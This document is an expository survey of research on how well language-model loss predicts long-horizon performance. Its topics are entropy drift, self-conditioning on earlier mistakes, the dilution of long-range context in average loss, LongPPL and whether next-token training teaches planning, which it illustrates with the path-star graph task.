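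### Entropy calibration in larger models

Those models were tiny by later standards. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) returned to entropy, which doesn't require a reference model, and measured it in 19 base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters.

They call a model entropy calibrated if its average uncertainty about its own text equals its loss on human text:

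$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Both sides use the model's probabilities q, but the left side averages over texts the model writes (Q) and the right over texts people write (P). The difference is the calibration error. The model's text tends to become incoherent when the left side is too large, and becomes repetitive when it is too small.

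Cao and colleagues used 5,000 examples each of Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. They gave each model 128 tokens of an example to continue, with samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end, but entropy on the model's own text climbed throughout. Someone who checked only the loss would miss this rise in entropy.

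They then fitted a power law relating calibration error to model size. An exponent of zero means that size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means that the error falls faster as models grow.

| Text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Prediction from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
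| Code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

In the two older families, larger models had lower loss but drifted as much on prose as smaller ones. This is probably the clearest evidence that lowering the loss doesn't automatically reduce drift. In the newer families, larger models drifted less. At those families' scaling exponents, a model with 100 times as many parameters has about 45 percent less calibration error on prose and 80 percent less on code. Cao and colleagues suspect that developers achieved this by adding a late stage of training on better and less varied text, but the training details of three of the four families are secret.

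### The effect of rare words

The last column of the table comes from a simple theory of why prose improves so slowly. Suppose some words appear only once in a model's training data. The model must give them some probability, since people do use them, but it has little data on what follows them. If it generates one, it can't continue coherently, and its entropy stays high from then on. The risk of this at each step is the total probability the model gives to all such words.

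That risk depends on how common rare words are. If the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, then after m words of training data the risk falls roughly as

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. With more data, words that were rare appear more often, but the data also includes new words that the model has seen only once. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as much data roughly halves the risk. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the risk to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

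Real models can recover from a single rare word, and even from shuffled prefixes, which are much more disruptive. Cao and colleagues use rare words to stand for rare facts and ideas of every kind. Their predictions fit the measurements fairly well, but the measurements cover only three kinds of text, and code differs from prose in other ways that might keep a model from drifting, such as its strict grammar.

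### Less drift at a higher loss

People do get long, coherent texts from language models, because hardly anyone uses a base model with plain sampling. Lowering the temperature or excluding the least likely tokens makes the model less likely to write something that disrupts the text that follows. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, temperatures between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced the entropy of generated text, and so did instruction tuning. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the reduction went too far, and entropy fell below the loss.

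All these changes raised the loss on human text, so a developer who chose between a base model and its instruction-tuned version by loss alone would choose the base model, whose long outputs are less stable.

The higher loss does reflect a real drawback. A tuned model gives less probability to unusual things people write, so its outputs are less varied. This matters when someone wants many different attempts at a hard problem, since an unusual attempt may be the one that works.

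The trade-off may be avoidable in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated without increasing its loss if one can predict, for each possible next token, how uncertain the model will be over the rest of the text. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high uncertainty but can leave harmless rare tokens alone, whereas a low temperature makes both less likely. The procedure extends the one-word lookahead of Braverman and colleagues to the whole remaining text. But it requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so it is impractical for real models.

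### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Rising entropy shows that a model has become less certain, but not that it has made mistakes. To count errors, Sinha and colleagues chose a task with one right answer at every step. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds that number to a running total and reports the new total. Because the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires and the sequence of words serves as the plan, any failure must be a mistake in carrying out the plan.

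The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went many more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, although the task required no additional knowledge.

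Accuracy on individual turns fell as a run went on. This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. This drop largely disappeared in bigger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

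Planting the errors gives much stronger evidence than observing that errors follow errors, because a difficult task could have caused all the observed errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several results of this kind and describes the planted-error experiment as the closest to an intervention.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is related to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In both cases, the model produces what is most likely to come next. A page of sums full of mistakes probably has more mistakes further down, so a model that predicted only correct answers there would have a higher loss. Next-token training may therefore train models to self-condition. That would explain why larger models, which are better at predicting continuations, still self-condition.

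### How reasoning changes the result

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step didn't remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation. Or the models may work out each turn afresh, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers, and a Gemma3 model performed better when its context held only its most recent turns. Both findings are some evidence for the second explanation. Limiting the context suits a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but most long work depends on much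 older material.

Asking models to check their previous total before each answer worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

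| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | more than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps, according to the formula for task length. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so the large gap between them comes from what happened after pretraining, and no one could have detected it by measuring the base model's loss.

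A transformer could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which probably require sequential steps, and saw a similar pattern. A larger weakness is that their measure of success counts any mistake as a failure, even one that the model corrects on the next turn. The test therefore measures how often models make mistakes more than how well they repair them.

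They also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agents by reading descriptions of what had gone wrong. About 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, seemed to fit, as did 33 percent in simulated online shopping and 48 percent in simulated household tasks. These are rough judgements, since an agent may repeat the same actions simply because it doesn't know how to do the task.

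### Replications and limits of self-conditioning

Several studies from 2026 support the main finding. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how many of a model's earlier statements in a long answer were correct, and found that this strongly affected the accuracy of later statements. Length separately reduced accuracy. Accuracy across the whole answer mattered about twice as much as accuracy in the last ten statements, so a few correct statements may not make up for a bad start. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

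*Pigeonholing* (2026) extends the finding to commercial models, reporting that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can lead them to make mistakes even on problems where they were confident at first. For GPT-4.1, success on spatial reasoning problems after two wrong answers was almost unrelated to success without them, with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the wrong answers seem to have changed less about which problems those models could solve. These correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

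When an agent's tool call fails, the call and the error message normally stay in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that this made six small models more likely to make the same call. They repeated it exactly on 19 percent of items, though they had never chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the context. The models could sometimes use the error message, but their tendency to copy the call was stronger.

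*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that copying a mistake is different from making new ones. In its experiment, Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning. At each step it had to write a count of the records so far, copy or add up some details, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps over 20 runs, but became several times more likely to misjudge whether a code was new.

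Serval then changed one of the model's own counts by ten. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Adding one each time was easy, so the planted error caused no new mistakes, but every later count was wrong. When an exact reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. This is one small model on one artificial task, but the result suggests that an error does more lasting damage when nothing in the context contradicts it.

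Irrelevant text can also make a model drift, even if the model has made no mistakes so far. When a block of it came before every step, the model lost count in all 20 runs and rarely returned to the correct number.

### Whether models can correct themselves

To recover from an error, a model has to notice it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a well-known finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside information, and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to find by review. If so, self-correction could get harder as models improve, though they would need it less often.

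Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct themselves by inserting artificial errors into worked solutions and training the models to spot and fix them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks. Models sometimes recognized their own mistakes and then repeated them. The artificial errors covered the models' real ones fairly well, but the differences between them still did considerable harm. Wu and colleagues think this helps to explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own mistakes.

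Models recover much better when outside information reveals their errors. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment for AI agents, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment pointed out, often after much trial and error. They did worse when nothing indicated a problem. For example, they would read an instruction early on and leave out its final step much later. This suggests that agents often fail to notice mistakes they could have repaired.

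Recovery has a large effect over a long task, as in Miranda's two-state model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reaches a similar conclusion and cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, the most common type of long-horizon error was a step that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result.

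Developers can also structure a task so that errors are less likely to spread. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a task into isolated steps made long runs more reliable. But if the steps are completely isolated, the model has nothing to check its answer against. The method therefore has the model look a few steps ahead and combines the overlapping predictions, which gives the model enough context to correct local errors.

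*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model compute an MD5 checksum, a short code derived from a file, through 196 tool calls that depended on one another. A single wrong bit early in the calculation spoils the final result, and the paper presents the outcome as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. If no errors are repaired, completing such a chain correctly half the time requires an accuracy of about 99.6 percent per call. But the MD5 procedure is fixed in advance, so the model never has to decide what to do next.

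The experiments settle part of the dispute by showing that base models drift when they continue from their own output. Teacher-forced loss can't measure this. The drift has been far milder than the worst case, and reasoning training and other post-training reduce it.

It is less clear whether the newest models have overcome it. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write programs that simulate chains of physical events, the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still fell as the chains got longer, though longer chains are also harder to plan. The success of reasoning models on the running sum also doesn't show that they can repair flawed work. All the words they had to add up were still in the context, so they could get the right total without relying on their earlier answers. A programmer halfway through a large project, by contrast, has to build on the existing code, including its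 mistakes.

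## How much of the average loss depends on distant context

To build on its own earlier work, a model has to use text from far back in its context. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document depend entirely on something said much earlier, such as the name of a witness or the value of a constant. If a model's loss on each of those tokens is 5 nats when it can't use the distant text and zero when it can, then using that text lowers the total loss by 100 nats but the average loss by only 0.01 nats per token.

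A model with no long-range ability could lower its average loss by the same amount by giving every correct token a 1 percent higher probability. At Chinchilla's size, the scaling law predicts the same reduction from about 30 percent more training compute.

### Low loss with a short memory

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. Researchers who extend the window often report perplexity as evidence that the extension works. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by measuring perplexity on 50 books. Three models with windows over 100,000 tokens received 76,000 tokens at a time, while Llama 2 received only the 4,000 tokens before each prediction. In a separate test, they asked the long-context models to find one cat's name in a list of 3,200 people and their cats.

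| Model | Loss on books, in nats per token | Names found |
|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.878 | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, last 4,000 tokens only | 1.935 | not tested |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 2.069 | 38% |

Llama 2 had a lower loss than two of the three long-context models. YaRN had the lowest loss but almost never found the right name. LongLoRA did best on every long-context task.

The comparison slightly favors Llama 2, because it nearly always had 4,000 tokens of context, whereas the others began each block of 76,000 tokens with none. Yi also splits text into tokens differently, so its loss isn't strictly comparable. Three models are too few to show that loss and long-context performance are unrelated, but the experiment does show that a model can predict long books well without a long context. A year earlier, *Giraffe* (2023) had reported a similar problem among extended versions of a single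 model. Perplexity rose sharply once a text was too long for a version to handle, but below that length, ranking the versions by perplexity gave a different order from ranking them by their scores on a retrieval test.

Nearby text is usually enough to predict the next token. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that a model had predicted correctly and confidently in documents of up to 7,000 tokens, and looked for the shortest preceding passage that still produced the right prediction. For 75 to 80 percent of these tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough. That figure probably overstates how often short context is enough, because it excludes tokens the model got wrong or was unsure about, and more context might help most with those. Reproducing the model's full set of probabilities, rather than just the right prediction, often took more context.

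### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* that perplexity is a poor measure of long-context ability because it averages over all tokens. They first used LongEval, a test in which a model has to look up a number in a long list of labelled lines. Most of the words in the answer repeat the question, and only the number depends on the list. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the other words hardly did.

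Ordinary text doesn't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues find the important tokens by taking context away. A strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if

$$\ln q_{\text{full}}-\ln q_{\text{short}}>2\quad\text{and}\quad\ln q_{\text{full}}>-2$$

The first condition means that the distant text makes the token more than seven times as probable. The second requires a probability above about 0.14 with the full context, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict from any amount of text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. In a collection of government reports, the longer context raised the log-probability of fewer than 10 percent of tokens by more than 2 nats.

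Fang and colleagues then compared several models' perplexities on 50 of these reports with their scores on three long-context benchmarks. LongBench consists mainly of realistic tasks such as summarizing, while LongEval and RULER are artificial retrieval tests. If models with lower perplexity scored higher, the correlations would be close to −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
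| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The loss already contained the information, but other tokens obscured it. However, LongPPL's second condition excludes tokens that follow from a subtle inference Qwen misses. The measure therefore favours dependencies that a model can already handle, many of which may be repeated names and phrases. It also has no advantage on short texts. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare styles of short step-by-step reasoning, it reached correlations of about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

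Correlations across models could also reflect other differences between the models. Training experiments are better evidence, because they change only the weight each token gets. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on books with a loss that counts a token up to five times as much if distant text makes it more probable. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46 percent, compared with 24 percent after training with the ordinary loss, and the RULER score was 49.7, compared with 42.7. On LongBench, the gain was only 1.3 points.

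*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example of such a token from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the character Melquíades reappears after an absence of 10,000 tokens. Widening the context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the loss on the first token of his name from 4.84 to 3.76 nats. In the same phrase, the loss on the word "inspired" was more than 8 nats with either window, because the novelist could have chosen many other words.

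Giving such tokens extra weight can lower performance on other tasks. In one setting, Llama 3's LongBench score rose from 44.4 to 46.5, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.4 to 60.2. A milder setting improved the LongBench score by less but did not lower the MMLU score.

### Near-zero loss on a wrong answer

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proves that a model's average log-perplexity can approach zero on an input that it confidently gets wrong. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model can copy a string of zeros of any length with near certainty at every position, and the last zero is then changed to a one. In standard transformers, changing one token affects the output less as the prompt grows, so if the string is long enough, the model will still write only zeros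 and get the last digit wrong.

Say the model gives that last digit a probability of one in a million. The loss on that digit is 13.8 nats, which adds 0.014 to the average over 1,000 digits and 0.00014 over 100,000. The average loss is therefore almost zero even though the model almost always gets the copy wrong. The training signal from the error also shrinks as the string gets longer, so more training on such strings barely helps.

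A small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B both behaved roughly as predicted, although Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. The theorem assumes perfect copying of arbitrarily long strings, which real models don't achieve. It proves that the average loss can hide a fatal error, but not that this happens often.

Veličković and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a problem even without dilution. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always has the same confidence c in its answer. Its average loss is

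$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

On a choice between two options, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but always 99.9 percent confident has a loss of 0.69 nats, the same as assigning each option 50 percent. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and always 80 percent confident has a loss of 0.50 nats, so choosing by loss would favor the less accurate model. Measuring loss only on key tokens, as LongPPL does, wouldn't prevent this.

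### Small gains on many tokens

The 20-token example assumes that distant text matters a great deal to a few tokens and not at all to the rest. A second study, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found a different pattern. Using text from six books, it repeatedly doubled the context given to three long-context models and recorded how the loss on each token changed.

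Doubling the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered the loss on 53 to 55 percent of tokens and raised it on 44 or 45 percent. Doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 still lowered the loss on 40 to 45 percent and raised it on 35 to 42 percent. This second doubling reduced the average loss by 0.008 or 0.009 nats, depending on the model. That is close to the 0.01 nats in the invented example, but it was the net result of changes to a large share of the tokens.

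These percentages are easy to misread, because a token counts as a gain however little its loss fell. Even irrelevant text would slightly raise or lower most tokens' probabilities, and perhaps half of the tokens would improve by chance. At the last doubling, the share of tokens that improved exceeded the share that worsened by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

The loss fell most on nouns, adjectives and tokens that completed a phrase repeated in the added text, so the improvement wasn't all noise. But the models also became more confident with longer contexts, even where their top prediction was wrong, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall in loss. Distant text therefore helps with more than a few plot points, but some of the help comes from repeated wording rather than from following the story.

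### Comparisons among similar models

Models from different developers differ in much besides their use of context. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, removed most of these differences by extending one model, Llama 2 7B, in ten ways. Methods that required further training all used the same data. Perplexity on books then generally did track long-context performance, as seven of the ten versions show:

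| Extension method | Perplexity | Finding a planted sentence | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-32K | 5.79 | 83.7 | 59.4 |
| CLEX | 5.82 | 71.1 | 52.2 |
| PI | 5.85 | 42.1 | 57.7 |
| YaRN | 5.85 | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Self-Extend | 6.11 | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| LM-Infinite | 6.71 | 23.9 | 12.3 |
| LongLoRA | 9.89 | 20.3 | 3.5 |

The trend from top to bottom is clear, but the first four versions have almost the same perplexity, while their RULER scores range from 37 to 59. LM-Infinite attends only to the opening tokens and a local window, and it can hardly retrieve anything from the middle of a long text, yet its perplexity is just 16 percent above the best. In this experiment, high perplexity was a sign that a version had failed badly, but perplexity was a poor guide to which of the others was best.

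*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) concluded from this study and from LongPPL that perplexity effectively measures long-context ability after all, but a larger experiment has since made that hard to accept for the ordinary average. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, first on the same 140 billion tokens and then on the same 10 billion tokens of long text. The models differed mainly in four design details, such as whether most layers could attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. Well-known open models use all of these designs.

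Scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at a length of 32,000 tokens. Loss at the end of pretraining explained 29 percent of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of long-text training explained only 6 percent. The number of harmful design choices in each model, out of four, explained 67 percent. More training didn't remove the differences, since the Llama 3 design did better after one billion tokens of long text than the worst design did after 50 billion.

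LongPPL again agreed closely with the benchmarks, though not for every model. The model with the third-highest HELMET score had a worse LongPPL than one that scored 11 points lower.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their models varied by different amounts. Lu and colleagues included versions that barely worked, with perplexities far above the rest, whereas the 26 models had similar losses before the long-text training. Such small differences in loss can't explain much, so the result doesn't make loss useless for comparing a small model with a far larger one. It is still some evidence against the third view, on which base models with the same data, tokenizer and later training should rank by loss, though the later training here was further next-token prediction rather than reinforcement learning.

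### When training reaches long-range structure

The amount of distant text a model can use also depends on how much data it has learned from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turn this into a theory of why loss falls with more data at the rate it does. They start from two measurable properties of text. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of what came before. If H_n is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, then approximately

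$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which is roughly as n^(−β).

A model can learn a link only if it stands out from chance. In a training set of P tokens, chance produces apparent links with a strength of about 1/√P. The links at distance n are therefore detectable only while n^(−β) is larger than that, so the furthest distance at which context is useful grows as

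$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a model quickly learns to use everything within this distance. The remaining excess loss is then the uncertainty that only more distant text could remove:

$$L-H_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

| Text | γ | β | Predicted scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
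| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

The losses of small transformers trained on different amounts of each text followed the predicted curves well, although Cagnetta and colleagues hadn't fitted the exponent to those curves. Also as expected, the loss at longer context lengths needed more data before it improved.

According to this theory, models learn short-range structure first and long-range structure last. Doubling the useful distance takes 3.4 times as much data for the stories and 3.7 times as much for Wikipedia. Halving the excess loss requires using context from 8 to 14 times further back. Late reductions in loss would then come mostly from using more distant context, which supports the claim that the last bits of loss matter most. For models of one design trained on one kind of text, loss would be a better guide to how far back they use context than the dilution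 example suggests.

The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, and in WikiText the links weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the WikiText exponent still held at longer distances, going from 30 tokens to 30,000 would take about 400,000 times as much data. WikiText has around 100 million words, so that would be about 40 trillion tokens. Yet Bertsch and colleagues got useful long-context performance from a model with 70 billion tokens of pretraining and 10 billion of long text. One possible reason is that a model that has learned to look up a name 50 tokens back can use the same method at 5,000, without learning each distance separately.

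Developers' training schedules also affect when long-range ability appears. They usually pretrain on short contexts, which takes less compute, and add long ones near the end, so the ability would appear late even if the theory were wrong.

### Reading a long text and acting over a long task

In most of the benchmarks in these comparisons, a model reads a long text and gives a short answer. Bertsch and colleagues left out the HELMET tasks that require long answers because their models were early in training. A good LongPPL is therefore evidence that a model can read a long text, which it must do to complete a long task. For example, a programmer who doesn't know what an existing function does will probably call it incorrectly.

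But in a retrieval test, the prompt specifies which line the model has to find. In a long project, the model has to notice for itself that a decision made 50,000 tokens ago affects the function it is now changing. It then has to work out what follows and choose what to do, perhaps giving up an approach it has spent hours on. Close attention to the context can even do harm if the model's earlier mistakes make it more likely to make new ones.

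## Whether next-token training teaches planning

Long tasks also require a model to choose early steps for the sake of later ones. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to do this. The argument about compounding errors assumes that a trained model predicts well from correct context and that errors start only in rollouts. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which the trained model doesn't predict well even from correct context.

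### The path-star task

The task uses a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with connections between them. Several unbranched chains of nodes, called arms, lead out from one central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then gives the central node and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the central node to that end node.

An easy way to find the path is to start at the end node and look up each previous node until reaching the center. This requires no search because only one route leads back. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must trace the whole arm before it writes the first node.

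Under teacher forcing, the context always contains the correct previous node. The model can therefore predict every node except the first by finding the previous node in the list and copying its neighbor. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Suppose there are five arms, and the model has to predict a path of 50 nodes. If it has learned only the cheat, it gives each of the five possible first nodes a probability of 1/5 and predicts the other 49 with certainty. Its mean loss is

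$$\frac{\ln 5+49\times 0}{50}\approx 0.03$$

nats per node, yet it writes the right path only 20 percent of the time.

This is consistent with the guarantee from Pinsker's inequality. The total excess loss on the path is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. With that much loss, the inequality allows a success rate up to 90 percentage points below perfect, and the model's is 80 points below. A low enough loss would still guarantee success, but ordinary training never reaches a loss that low.

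### Training on path-star graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, a recurrent network. Each model learned from 200,000 graphs of one shape and then took a test on new graphs of the same shape. All three did about as well as guessing an arm at random, or worse. They also trained models to write the path backwards, and tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the true path in the context with identical dummy tokens. GPT-2 Large wrote the correct path this often:

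| Arms | Nodes per path | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Compounding errors didn't cause the failure. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, the small transformer nearly always completed the path, even when it was 40 nodes long. When they supplied the first node of a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 arms, which the models had difficulty learning at all.

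Writing the path backwards makes the task easy because the model can then find each node with a single lookup from the previous one. Teacherless training prevents the cheat because the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the last nodes first, which suggests it was working back from the goal. Teacherless training failed on the graphs with the longest paths and the most arms, and models trained from scratch mostly couldn't learn the task this way at all.

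Even after a model has mastered the easy nodes, the first node remains hard to learn because predicting it takes a whole chain of lookups, and one wrong link makes the answer wrong. Partial progress therefore doesn't lower the loss. If a model had to find the right operation among ten candidates at each of five steps, only one combination in 100,000 would work. GPT-2 Large also did no better than chance when it had to predict only the first node. The cheat does harm because the model learns to predict the later nodes with it, and those nodes could otherwise have taught the model to trace an arm one step at a time.

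*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes this as a failure of optimization, because a transformer can represent the solution and learn it under a slightly different objective. Cao and Vempala's guarantee doesn't apply, since training never reaches the lowest loss.

### Why the task is hard

Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* and traced part of it to the prompt's layout. In this kind of transformer, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, which makes it hard to join connections that appear in random order. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and put the question before the graph, small models learned the task in all 11 trials, on graphs with up to five arms. However, Frydenlund later pointed out that this layout allows a shortcut.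 The model can find the first node by counting back from the goal, because the number of positions between them is always the same.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives better evidence. Models learned some graphs when the arms were mixed together but each arm's own connections stayed in order, which rules out counting back. They also learned some graphs with all the connections shuffled if training hid parts of the true path or replaced them with random nodes, much as scheduled sampling does. A model that can't see the previous node has to trace two or three connections instead of one, and learning these short traces helps it learn the full one.

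Frydenlund calls the broader claim against next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited." That seems right, since such small changes make the task learnable. But every method struggled as the graphs grew, and none of the graphs had more than five arms or 15 nodes per arm. Without these changes, the models failed even on a graph of nine nodes.

Frydenlund's explanation also suggests that path-star is a poor model of planning in ordinary text. The task is hard because it has only one decision and no easier versions to practice on. Human writing contains two-line proofs as well as two-page ones, so a model might first learn to plan a little way ahead and then further.

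Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the problem to extend to stories. Their example is a novel in which the hero's friend turns traitor and later proves to have been a double agent. The novelist had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal, but a model given the text of the betrayal can predict the revelation without planning. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then force explanations onto them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has this problem. Their evidence outside graphs is an experiment in which a small transformer learned to add three-digit numbers from fewer examples with teacherless training.

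### Training models to look further ahead

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep next-token training but rearrange the data. They copy a piece of later text to an earlier point, between special markers, so that the model learns to state a goal before working towards it. For path-star graphs, they put some later nodes in front of the path, but never the difficult first node.

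On five-node paths with 2, 5 and 20 arms, this raised accuracy from 50, 20 and 5 percent to 100 percent, even when the model wrote the path directly without stating a goal. With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at 50 percent when the model wrote the path directly, but rose to 91 percent when it first wrote some of the later nodes itself. The method also helped on a graph algorithm that requires backtracking, raising accuracy on the largest problems from 27 to 48 percent.

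Multi-token prediction changes the training objective by adding output layers, called heads, that learn to predict tokens further ahead. Developers can discard these heads after training. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 both used this method. On path-star graphs, a head that predicts two nodes ahead needs two lookups rather than one, so it can still learn a shortcut instead of planning. Mahajan and colleagues found that even four extra heads weren't enough to solve a graph with two arms of length 8.

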